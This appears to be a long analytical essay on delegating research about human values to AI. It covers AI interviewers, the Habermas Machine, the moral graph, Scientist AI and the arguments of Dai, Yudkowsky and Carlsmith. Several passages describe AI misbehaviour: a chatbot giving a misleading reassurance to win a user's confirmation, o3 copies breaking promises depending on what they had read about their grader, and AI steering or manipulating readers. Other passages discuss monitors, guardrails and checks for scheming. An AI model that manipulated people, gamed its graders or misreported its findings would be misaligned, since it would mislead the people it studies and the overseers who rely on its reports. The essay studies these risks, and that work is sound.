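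In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. The system thus owed much of its success to its model of people. This search for approval is the in-loop optimisation that Kumar and Garrabrant warned about, but the participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements and could object to them.

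### Interviews with 80,000 people

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has carried out interviews on a much larger scale. It introduced a tool called Anthropic Interviewer with a test on 1,250 professionals (Anthropic, 2025). Researchers set a study's goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers revise it. Claude then interviews each person for 10 to 15 minutes, choosing follow-up questions based on their answers, and afterwards helps the researchers analyse the transcripts.

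In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude's users to take part, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did within a week. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the interviewer asked participants what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether it had already taken a step in that direction, and how its development might go against what they value. Claude sorted the answers into categories. The most common hope was to do better work (18.8%), followed by personal transformation (13.7%) and help with managing life (13.5%). The most common worry was that AI is unreliable (26.7%).

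Anthropic told people beforehand how it would use their answers, and removed identifying details before a small team of researchers analysed the answers. Staff also looked for remaining personal details in the quotations Claude picked out. These safeguards mainly protect privacy. For the first study, Anthropic also published the transcripts with participants' consent, so outsiders can check how the interviewer influenced the answers.

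That study also compared what people said with records of how people use Claude. In the interviews, 65% described AI's main role as working with them and 35% as doing the task for them. In Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. The gap gives some indication of how far interviews alone can mislead, but it doesn't prove that anyone misdescribed their habits, because the two samples differed and users may rework Claude's output after a chat ends.

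In a later study, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, according to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026). People who used AI deliberately tended to report higher well-being, while time spent on Claude made almost no difference. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic*, an article on the same study, the company combined the survey with AI-led interviews and data from participants' accounts, and the study had no outside review.

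A company that knows both what people say they value and how they actually spend their time can model them much better than it could from interviews alone. It could use that model to help people live by their own standards or to keep them using the product. Anthropic is testing a feature that lets users state how they want Claude to interact with them, so that Claude can remember it, and will measure whether this makes their use more deliberate. The company also says that the interviews help shape how it builds Claude, so the findings affect a system that talks to the people who were interviewed.

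Sociologists have been building AI interviewers too. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compared text-chat interviews led by AI with ones led by people. Both took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions per minute and collected substantially more text from respondents. Models instructed to interview people evidently do ask questions, whereas o3 tended not to in MindGames.

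### Questions that suggest their answers

A language model that interviews people can steer them by how it chooses questions, words follow-ups, summarizes their answers, asks them to confirm that summary, and selects what they or later readers see.

Anthropic's magic-wand question assumes that AI should do something for the respondent, so someone who mainly wants less AI has no natural answer. The interviewer also asked everyone about hopes before concerns, which Anthropic acknowledges may have led people to dwell on the positive and to voice fears that mirrored their hopes. It argues that an effect of the interview's structure should have been roughly the same for every topic, whereas people who raised a particular benefit were between 1.6 and 3.0 times as likely to raise the matching harm, depending on the topic. This is a reasonable argument that the order doesn't explain everything, but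 Anthropic would have had to ask some people about their concerns first to learn how much it does explain.

The two older projects tested whether their results would carry over to new questions. Participants in the moral graph trial were just as likely to choose values that came from a different question as values from their own (38.3% against 38.2%). The Habermas Machine also worked on topics not covered in its training. Neither result shows what people would have said if the researchers had framed the same topic differently.

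Follow-up questions can affect which values people express. Many of Anthropic's respondents first talked about productivity, then about time with their families when the interviewer asked what they hoped productivity would make possible. The follow-up may have uncovered what they really wanted, or it may have prompted them to give a more respectable reason. If an interviewer asked Nora what her afternoon cake makes room for, she might describe a welcome break in a hard day. If it asked what she would tell a younger sister with the same habit, she might talk about her health. Both answers could be sincere, but whoever chose the question would determine which one was recorded.

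In the 2025 study, Anthropic's instructions to the interviewer included the researchers' hypotheses about each group of professionals. Human interviewers usually have expectations too, but these differ from person to person, so their biases may partly cancel out. One model that interviews 80,000 people is likely to repeat the same bias throughout. *AInterviewer* (2026) criticises earlier AI interviewers for giving researchers too little control over how questions are worded, and offers a platform with stricter interview guides. The Habermas Machine avoids this problem because it doesn't interview anyone. People write their opinions alone before they see anything the machine has produced.

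### Summaries and the request to confirm them

People may accept a fluent summary of their views even if it isn't quite what they meant. Participants said their view had not changed after 60.3% of discussions with the Habermas Machine. But after 66.6% of discussions, they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of what they now thought. These figures add up to 126.9%, so participants must have given both answers at least 26.9% of the time.

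The machine may have expressed participants' views better than they had, or participants may have adopted some of the group's position without noticing. The survey can't distinguish the two, and participants would give the same answers if a system were deliberately shifting their views gradually.

Tessler and colleagues checked the statements for slant, using a language tool to score how strongly each text agreed or disagreed with the proposal. Groups that saw more statements on the majority's side were not significantly more likely to move towards the majority. The researchers repeated the test with 200 people representative of the British population. After discussion, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier asylum rules rose from 39% to 51%. Groups whose statements leaned towards agreement did not move significantly further in that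 direction, so the researchers conclude that bias in the model did not cause the shifts.

This is more than most projects have done, but it doesn't rule out steering. The second test found weak evidence of an effect (*p* = 0.15), so a modest one remains possible. People's positions on the line also explained only 41% of the variation in their stated views, so the test would probably miss a statement that stayed in the middle of the line but changed the emphasis or dropped an awkward point. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those by human mediators, but no fairer as summaries.

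Asking people to confirm a summary should protect them from errors, but it can also wear them down. Klingefjord and colleagues include an interview with a Christian woman who wanted ChatGPT to advise a girl against an abortion. The chatbot eventually offered her a summary card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted this for Christians, but objected that encouraging people in other faiths would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. When it asked if she was satisfied, she said no. It asked again, this time only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered yes, "but only with fellow Christians", after which the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

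The chatbot's reassurance was misleading, because the moral graph is meant to collect values that could guide a model's conversations with everybody, and her value went into it. The printed card does not mention her condition. This could have happened without anyone intending it, since the chatbot's task was to arrive at a card she would confirm, and people usually say yes to a narrow enough question.

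The paper presents this interview as a success because it turned an ideological answer into a usable value. Klingefjord and colleagues also found that people whose first answers were ideological felt just as well represented as everyone else. But a skilful summary would make people feel represented whether or not it was accurate, so that feeling isn't an independent check on accuracy. One transcript doesn't show how often interviews go this way, and the researchers did not test how repeated requests affected people's answers.

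The Habermas Machine has a better record on this point. In an experiment with 245 people, some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that had not received their critiques, and people ranked these lower than the statements that took the critiques into account. The critiques evidently changed the text in ways people cared about. The revised statements also gave minority opinions greater weight, which supports the same conclusion.

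### Choosing what people see

GPT-4 wrote the moral graph's stories to make each character's change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted voters to see the reasoning behind each change, much as members of a citizens' assembly hear arguments before they vote. They concede that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. One way to test this would be to show half the participants a story in which the character changes from the second value to the first instead. If many people in each half approved of the change they read about, the votes would mostly measure how persuasively GPT-4 writes.

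The researchers point out that the graph contained only one small cycle, in which a series of supposed improvements led back to the starting point. This is weaker evidence of shared wisdom than it sounds, because with only 100 arrows among 85 values, there were probably few loops in which a cycle could appear. GPT-4 also selected which values to connect. If it consistently wrote stories in the direction it treated as more plausible, and people approved most of them, the graph would look orderly whatever people thought.

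The Habermas Machine's selection works on wording. Suppose one draft in four leaves out the point on which a group disagrees most, and everyone would rank such a draft above the others. The chance that at least one of 16 drafts leaves it out is

1 − 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 0.99

so the group would almost never see the disputed point in the winning statement, although the drafting model included it three times out of four. These numbers are invented, and in practice the critiques would give people a chance to put the point back. But they would have to notice that it was missing.

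Some critics object to the aim of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with free deliberation, and one by Palomo Hernández that the target, the training data and the method of counting all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar complaint about an earlier Anthropic project that selected principles for AI by broad support. One of the most widely supported principles was that the AI should "choose the response that has the most good qualities", which everyone can endorse because it rules out almost nothing. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can also describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it.

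The selection continues after the interviews. Claude assigned each of the 80,508 people to a single category of hope and picked representative quotations for publication. Anthropic's researchers worked with it on the analysis, but a small team can't read every transcript closely. The people who rely on such a report, including those who decide how to build the next model, mostly see what Claude selected.

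### From mediators to representatives

Google's researchers have since suggested that a Habermas Machine could be built from ordinary chatbots with suitable instructions, though in their own test the specially trained system did better than a newer general model. They also point out that the rule for counting votes is separate from the language models and open to inspection. An organiser could change it to give minorities more weight, and anyone could see the change. The predictor can't be inspected in this way, and Tessler and colleagues call for tools that continuously check whether the mediator is treating people fairly.

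*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. An AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but people still have to read the drafts, write replies and come back as the discussion develops. Representatives would let far more people take part, and they would also rely more heavily on a model of each person. The Habermas Machine predicts how people will vote and then lets them vote, so they can correct its mistakes. A representative that speaks for someone who isn't following the discussion has to rely on its predictions, and that person may never find out which predictions were wrong.

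## Designs that limit what a researcher AI can do with its knowledge

An AI that interviews people or speaks for them has a good model of people and a way to reach them, so its users have to trust it not to manipulate them. Developers can train a system to behave well, but further training can undo that. Some researchers would rather design the system to lack one of the things manipulation requires: knowledge of people, a way to influence them, or an objective that manipulation would serve.

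### An AI that only explains and predicts

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads an attempt to remove the objective. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. They argue that the loss of control they fear requires an AI to have intelligence, the ability to act on the world and goals of its own, which correspond roughly to knowledge, a channel and an objective. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and would act on the world only through its answers.

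The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what caused the data, and gives each theory a weight proportional to

2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories about Nora have equal weight, and one gives a 90% chance that she will regret tomorrow's cake while the other gives 10%. The inference machine should answer 50%, but an ordinary network might rely on one theory and give a confident wrong answer. Exact averaging would take far too long, so a neural network learns to approximate it, partly from examples generated by the world model.

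Chatbots pick up what people tend to say, whether or not it is true. Scientist AI's developers would instead convert each text into a record of who said what. If Nora tells a survey that she doesn't care for cake, the system learns only that she said so, and has to infer whether she meant it or was embarrassed. This suits interviews well, since people's answers depend so much on the questions. In the follow-up paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out what this conversion has to achieve, but they do not yet have a finished method.

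The system could also help to plan research. It would favour experiments that are likely to reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right, and people would carry them out. Suppose it considers it equally likely that Nora loves cake and that she is merely tempted. If someone offers to let her order cake for next week, she says yes with probability 0.9 if she loves it and 0.2 if she is tempted, or 0.55 overall. The expected gain in information is

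*H*(0.55) − ½*H*(0.9) − ½*H*(0.2) ≈ 0.40 bits

where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer. Another day's sales record would add nothing, because both theories predict that she buys the cake.

### Why it should have no reason to steer people

Scientist AI would never receive feedback on how people reacted to its answers. Its training would compare its probabilities with a fixed body of data, so changing a reader's mind could not improve its score. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. This method also bars developers from choosing between versions based on what happened after release, so they could not keep a version because it wrote the most convincing reports.

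Bengio and colleagues give further reasons to expect that the system won't use its answers to steer events. Each properly posed question has only one correct probability, so the system can't choose among correct answers for their effect. It keeps no memory between questions, so it would struggle to carry out a long plan. A theory that included a hidden agenda would also be longer, and ten extra bits of length would divide its weight by 1,024.

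A real network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and its errors might happen to be dangerous. The 2026 paper therefore sorts all possible predictors into bands according to how far they are from the ideal. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the most by which training multiplies that share. Then

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

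This follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the safety case depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences, and *R* to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, Scientist AI checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users means wrongly approving 100 replies to each. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

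Bengio and colleagues offer that number only as an illustration, and it is far too reassuring. Errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If one predictor in a thousand had a general blind spot for flattery, about one in a thousand might make all 10,000 errors together. Their theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and they acknowledge that nobody has formally shown that *R* is small for any specific danger. They suggest testing the claim by searching for dangerous predictors within a band, since finding many would refute it. The argument also does not cover harm from a single honest mistake, so it gives little assurance against one misleading report on what voters want.

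The paper includes a toy example of what an ideal predictor could not do. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down one step at a time, and published forecasts influence which way it goes. If nothing in the data distinguishes up from down, any push the forecasts give at −2 must be equal and opposite to the push at 2. The forecasts therefore can't steer the number towards 5, which would require pushing it up from both places, but they could still steer it towards 0. If the number stood for public opinion, this symmetry would prevent the predictor from favouring one side, but not from drawing opinion to the middle.

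### When the answer changes the outcome

A system that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who read its answers. Bengio and colleagues accept this and worry most about self-fulfilling predictions.

Suppose an app tells Nora how likely she is to buy cake tomorrow. If it gives a figure below 50%, she feels encouraged to resist and buys cake with probability 10%. If it gives a higher figure, she gives up and buys it with probability 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both be accurate, so aiming for accuracy doesn't determine which one the app gives. Findings about values can work the same way. For example, a report that most residents want a bypass might persuade undecided residents to want one too.

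The 2025 paper suggests asking the system what would happen if its answer affected no one. That question has one answer, though the answer may stop being true once people read it. A second copy of the system would check whether publishing the answer could do harm.

In the 2026 version, the system predicts the effects of publishing each possible forecast. If several forecasts would come true once published, separate software chooses between them using rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm. Nora still gets a forecast that influences her, but anyone can look up why she got that one. People could inspect Li and Yin's target decision in the same way. However, somebody has to write the rules, and a rule that picks the 10% forecast assumes that Nora would be better off without cake, when the research was supposed to find out whether she would be.

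### What users could still do with it

Scientist AI would have no objective of its own, but a user could supply one. It would be very good at estimating how likely a message is to have a given effect, so a user who asked about enough messages could find the one that best served their purpose. Bengio and colleagues list tailored propaganda among the possible misuses.

The main technical defence is a guardrail, in which a copy of the system estimates the risk of releasing an answer and withholds it if the risk is too high. People would have to define what counts as harm, and philosophers still disagree about which nudges are manipulative. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a definition that withstood determined optimisation would arguably solve the whole AI alignment problem. Small permitted risks can also compound. If each answer is allowed to raise the odds of harm by 1%, 500 answers could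 raise them about 145-fold (1.01⁵⁰⁰). The paper leaves rules for limiting the total to future work, and its safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

The design also has a gap that matters particularly for value research, because it could be very good at reporting what people say, choose and later regret without settling what they value. If two accounts of what Nora wants predict exactly the same behaviour, no data can change their relative weights, which then depend only on the accounts' length. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity is a poor guide to values, so people would need to supply Scientist AI with the normative assumptions. Bengio and colleagues are fairly open about this kind of limit. Their system would record that someone said torture is wrong, but they argue for its accuracy only on claims that are definitely true or false, and they do not promise that it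 would discover moral truths.

So far the case for Scientist AI consists of arguments. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it, and Canada and Germany are backing the next phase with C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). They would first be used to monitor other AI systems and block harmful actions. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio compares this role to a psychologist's, so the design depends on understanding minds. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also promises help with research in fields from medicine to AI safety, and proposes experiments to test its own assumptions.

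### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can filter a subject out of the training data so that a model never learns it, or remove it afterwards with "unlearning" methods. The aim is similar to that of the behaviorist genie, but nobody has to monitor the finished system's reasoning.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, is the best-measured case. The researchers filtered text on biology that could help someone make a weapon out of the training data. The models kept most of their other abilities, and the missing knowledge was hard to restore with further training. That resistance is valuable for models that anyone can download and retrain. But the models could still use hazardous material if somebody put it in the prompt.

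Psychology is much harder to filter out than hazardous biology, because even novels, divorce papers, restaurant reviews and football gossip show what people want and how they fool themselves. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the relevant documents in a collection of a billion. If one document in 10,000 covers hazardous biology, 1,000 of these remain. If half of all documents reveal something about human motives, five million of these remain, and the filter has also removed nearly half the collection. A model trained on the rest would probably be much worse at working out what its users mean.

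Removing the knowledge after training is also unpromising. A model that understands why a customer is angry can use that understanding to apologise well or to sell the customer an upgrade, so an unlearning method that removed its ability to make the sale would probably also damage its ability to apologise.

Even a perfect training-data filter would not suit value research, because researchers would have to give the AI the knowledge that the filter had removed. To have an AI study Nora, they would have to show it her choices, explanations and regrets. *Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model can still use information that people give it.

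A narrower filter could still be useful. Researchers studying values need to know that Nora regrets her cake, but they seldom need records of which sales pitches worked on whom. In the 2025 political trials, a reward model trained on such records made open models more persuasive. Developers could withhold these records and sales manuals from a research system but leave in the diaries and novels. The benefit would be modest, since the open models had most of their persuasive effect without the reward model. The filter also wouldn't prevent persuasion that relies on a large supply of facts.

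### Keeping the knowledge away from the writing

Lopez has proposed letting a system use its model of a person to understand them, but not to choose its words. For example, it could conclude that Nora is tempted by cake, but would have to explain this to her as it would to anyone else.

One way to enforce a rule against tailoring text to the reader would be to split the work between two programs. An analyst studies the person and passes its findings to a writer that has no information about the reader. To test this, developers could give the analyst a different profile of the reader, keep the findings the same, and check that the text doesn't change. This rule is much easier to test than a ban on manipulation, because nobody has to decide which sentences are manipulative.

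The restriction would prevent frightening messages aimed at anxious readers. It would reduce ordinary persuasion less, since personalisation added very little in the political trials. A writer built from a language model would still have learned what people in general find convincing. The analyst could also steer readers by choosing which findings to pass on. The main drawback is a loss of clarity, because a good explanation for an economist may be useless to a teenager. Letting readers choose among a few fixed versions would restore some of that clarity.

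### Hiding the judges

Paul Christiano, who doubted that the behaviorist genie's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, suggested in 2021 hiding information about the people who judge a system's output. This addresses Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits, because a system that knows less about its judges will be less able to predict what they will accept.

In the experiments on o3 by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, whether the late copies broke their promise depended largely on what they had read about the grader, which suggests that this kind of information can matter a great deal. Without such documents, a system would know less about its grader, though it would still have whatever it had learned about graders in training. The experiments also used an automated grader, so they don't show how well hiding information about human judges would work.

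A system can also learn about judges from their verdicts. Thirty-three yes-or-no facts are enough, in principle, to single out one person among eight billion, so hundreds of verdicts could reveal a lot about one judge's tastes. Developers could limit this by changing judges often and removing their names and comments, though the comments are often the most useful feedback. In value research, they should also choose judges whom the system hasn't studied, which is easy if the research surveys one town but impossible if it covers everybody.

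Even then, the system would know that its judges are human. OpenAI's early summarising model learned to satisfy its raters by copying sentences, without needing to know who they were.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves | Value research still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | The system's own objective, and most of its channel | Knowledge of people, and the objectives of its users | Most, apart from the normative assumptions |
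| Filtering or unlearning psychology | Knowledge of people | Channel and objective | Very little |
| Filtering only records of persuasion | Some knowledge of which messages work | Other knowledge, channel and objective | Nearly all |
| Lopez's restriction | Knowledge of the reader, while writing | General rhetoric, channel and objective | Nearly all, with less suitable explanations |
| Hiding information about judges | Knowledge of the judges | Other knowledge, channel and objective | Nearly all, if the judges are not among the people studied |

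None of these designs completely prevents an AI from influencing people, because its research has to reach someone to be useful. Scientist AI limits that influence the most, since a bare probability gives a system much less opportunity to influence someone than a long conversation does. But few officials would change a policy because of a probability alone. They would ask for the reasons, which the 2026 design can supply as a list of statements in ordinary language. Training would favour reasons that improve the prediction, which is better than favouring reasons that please the reader. Someone would still have to shorten the list for a busy official, and could steer the official's decision by choosing what to leave out.

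The restrictions could be combined. Scientist AI could estimate what explains people's choices, a separate writer without reader profiles could put the results into words, and judges from outside the study could check them. Each measure would compensate for a weakness in another, for example by making it harder to tailor a report to the official who reads it. The combination would still depend on Scientist AI, which nobody has yet shown to work. Developers could try the other two measures now with ordinary language models, but those models would keep whatever objectives they learned in training.

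## The dispute over delegating research on human values

Even a well-designed research AI would pose some risk of manipulation, so people disagree over how much research on human values to delegate to AI, if any. AI companies already delegate much of their technical research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

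People see very little of this work directly. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents running at once on its main internal platform. Software screens every action before it happens, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of these reach a person. These checks may catch an agent that deletes the wrong files, but they would probably never flag a report that misleads only through its choice of true facts.

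### The quarrel of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much people should let AI decide (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Axios). The dispute was about the view that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Axios's sources called this view common inside Anthropic. Dean Ball of OpenAI called it extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety, but added that not all of them welcome the prospect (*Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, NDTV Profit). A few days earlier, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, The Straits Times).

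Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was absurd to attribute such a wish to him. He rejected government by AI outright but had mixed views on letting AI carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, remarks that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate these two questions.

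Research on human values falls between doing a task and governing. Finding out what a town's residents want is a task, but if the council acts on the findings, whoever produced them has a share in governing the town. Amodei hopes AI will help citizens find common ground while people still make the political decisions. Amodei also urges caution about using AI for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, because researchers may not be able to trust the AI's work.

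### Corrupting values by accident

*Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), by Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, is the best-known case against relying on AI for research on human values. Dai argued that even an AI that sincerely tries to help people could corrupt their values.

A machine learning program that recognises ordinary photographs may fail on a picture that someone has altered slightly to fool it (an adversarial example), or on scenes unlike any in its training data. Dai sees no reason to expect human judgments of value to be more robust. AI could give people so much power, so quickly, that their values no longer fit their situation. It could invent pleasures that some part of them can't resist. If asked for moral arguments, it might give wrong but extremely persuasive ones. An AI that tries to find out what people most want could end up searching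 for the cases where their judgment fails.

A simple model shows the problem with such a search. Suppose that an option's appeal to someone is the sum of its real merit and an error of judgment. Both vary independently around zero along bell curves, with standard deviations σₘ and σₑ. Then

expected merit = appeal × σₘ² / (σₘ² + σₑ²)

On average, half of an option's appeal is real if merit and error vary equally, but only a tenth is real if error varies three times as much. An AI that compares millions of options will find one with enormous appeal, and in the second case nine tenths of that appeal will probably be error.

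That alone would not be a disaster, because in this model a more appealing option is still better on average. People would merely overestimate how much they had gained. Dai's fear is justified only if enormous errors are far more common than enormous merits. In that case, the most appealing option might be hardly better than one picked at random. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth about human values.

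Dai's critics replied that people also judge by explicit reasoning, which has served them fairly well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, and that they tend to stop and think when it clashes with their intuitions. Dai granted that this habit often protects people from one another, but doubted that it would withstand a powerful AI, because reasoning and intuition can easily go wrong in the same direction.

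Another critic asked why an AI that shared a person's values wouldn't also share that person's wish to keep those values uncorrupted. Dai answered that many people have given the danger no thought, and an AI that was only as concerned as its user would not try very hard to prevent it. An AI that was more concerned might get stuck, because it couldn't ask for guidance without risking the influence it was trying to avoid. This is a serious problem for research on human values, which consists largely of asking people questions.

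Dai concedes that people would invent new addictions even without AI, but worries that AI will speed up these inventions more than it speeds up learning how to handle them. Research on human values is part of that learning, though, so leaving all of it to slower human researchers could widen the gap.

### Attack and defence

The other problem Dai raises is that AIs that serve somebody else or have aims of their own could deliberately corrupt human values. Manipulation is fairly easy for an AI to learn because success is easy to measure, by checking whether the target has accepted the new values or started to behave more profitably for the manipulator. Defenders have to tell manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how anyone would train an AI to do that.

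People could refuse all outside contact, even with other people, who might be repeating what an AI told them, but they would also stop learning. People who doubt their values would lose more from this than people who are certain of them, because doubters need to hear the opposing arguments. Dai therefore expects people with simple, fixed values to have the advantage in such a contest.

The best reply is that defenders need value research more than manipulators do. A bakery can time coupons to reach a customer at weak moments using only its sales records, but an assistant designed to protect her must determine whether she would endorse the purchase. It could then hold the coupon until the next morning or warn her about the bakery's timing. Ending research on values would therefore deprive the assistant of the information it most needs while barely affecting the bakery.

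This reply is most convincing for companies, which can experiment on millions of customers. It is less convincing for someone who gets only one attempt, such as a fraudster with a single rich target, because that person can't learn by trial and error and would benefit a great deal from a ready-made account of the mistakes people make.

### The power of the work

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to having AI do alignment research at all. In late 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that fairly narrow systems might do this research better than people without being able to make long-term plans in the real world. Yudkowsky thought this was like asking for water that isn't wet. He argued that an AI able to do such work would be dangerous whatever method it used, because the work itself is so powerful. Having people carry out the AI's plans would be little protection, in his view, because any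 plan powerful enough to save people would also be powerful enough to do harm.

Rohin Shah replied that a safeguard can be useful without solving the problem. He argued that if people have to carry out an AI's plan, a disastrous plan must be complicated enough that they don't notice where it leads, and only a more intelligent AI could devise one. Shah expected AI to improve gradually, so for a time it would be useful but not yet able to deceive people on that scale. Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

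The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the fullest case for delegation in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He proposes aiming first for an AI that does this research as well as the top human experts, which is much less than superintelligence. Such an AI could work on limited tasks with short-term targets while people continue to supervise it. His main reason for trying is that safety research will probably come too late if it still depends on a few slow humans while AI speeds up the development of stronger AI.

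Anthropic's figures show that AI can now lead much technical research under supervision. This counts against the idea that any AI capable of serious research must be deadly. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he was talking about much more powerful work.

The power of value research depends mostly on how people use it. A mistake about how long commuters will wait for a bus does limited damage, and the city can change the timetable. If developers built a very powerful AI around a mistaken account of what people want, the damage could be enormous, even if the AI that wrote the account was no cleverer than a good sociologist. It therefore makes sense to consider how easily people could reverse a decision based on the findings, as well as how intelligent the researcher is.

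### When the judges are the people studied

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a single number to improve, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people can use experiments or proofs. They can evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy, only by thinking and arguing, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

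Research on human values includes all three kinds of research. Predicting whether Nora will buy cake gives a number. Explaining the purchase by temptation is at least partly ordinary science, because the explanation predicts what she would choose if she ordered a week ahead. Whether her wish at the counter or her wish the night before should count is a philosophical question.

Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first, then use it to improve the checks on conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. The researchers could check the answers because they would know where the mistakes are, but the test would only cover the kinds of mistake they thought to plant.

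A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* doubts that effort can fully close the gap with capabilities research, because alignment research may be inherently harder to automate. Capabilities work ultimately has objective measures such as revenue, and a company that fails can try again. Alignment depends on human judgment, which may be faulty, and a failure may be permanent.

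Findings about human values are also hard to check because the people who judge them are the people they describe, and reading a finding may change what those people value. Suppose an AI reports that a town's residents would, on reflection, give up parking spaces for trees, and 70% of the residents agree after reading the report. The AI may have described them correctly, or it may have persuaded them. The finding is now true either way, so asking them again will not show which happened.

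The town could do better by having a randomly chosen group of residents discuss the question before anyone publishes the report. Suppose 55% of them end up favouring the trees, compared with 70% of another random group who read the report first. The report then accounts for about 15 points. That doesn't prove manipulation, because the report may have contained useful information, but it gives investigators a reason to examine its contents. The test needs people whom the AI hasn't already influenced, and they may be hard to find in a town where most residents talk to the same chatbot every day.

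Defenders of delegation can fairly point out that human researchers have this problem too. Pollsters, economists and priests all influence the people they describe. Carlsmith answers that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, and that such evidence is harder to get for an AI.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a plan in which developers confirm that their research agents are not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, before delegating anything to them. An agent that is not scheming in this sense could still misbehave in isolated cases, such as by exploiting a flaw in how someone scores its work. It could therefore pass this check and still write whatever its readers like best.

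### The cost of not knowing

If people don't delegate this research, they may have to make major decisions with a poor understanding of what they want. The philosopher William MacAskill has called for work on AI that helps people reason about ethics, partly because choices made while AI advances quickly could shape the future for a very long time.

Human values may also need correcting. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss the argument that natural selection shaped some values in a way that gives people no reason to trust them. For example, people may care less about distant strangers only because their ancestors rarely met any. If so, an AI that faithfully served this indifference would spread the mistake widely. Dale and Saad contend that, on many views of ethics, solving the alignment problem requires dealing with such arguments.

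Dai accepts that these questions matter but doubts that AI is fit to answer them. Humans have made some philosophical progress over the centuries, but Dai has seen no comparable evidence that AI can. Dai also fears that by default an AI would aim to persuade people instead of doing the philosophy correctly.

Some advocates of delegation answer that AI should be compared with the hurried politicians and executives who would probably make the decisions otherwise, not with the best philosophers given a century to think. That's a good point about the quality of the thinking, but it doesn't make the AI's thinking any easier to check, and a hurried politician is poorly placed to notice a bad argument. Dai also wonders whether AIs would give different answers to different powerful people.

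Dai would prefer a pause in AI development, but thinks that without one, good strategic advice from AI would help a great deal if people could trust it. Carlsmith doesn't want AI to take over the decisions either. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which Carlsmith wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, argues against aiming for a perfectly benevolent AI ruler. Such a ruler's values would have to be almost exactly right, because it would act on them without accepting correction. Carlsmith would rather have AI that follows instructions safely and refuses to seize power, which leaves more room for error. Its account of human values can then contain mistakes, as long as people notice them and can still correct them.

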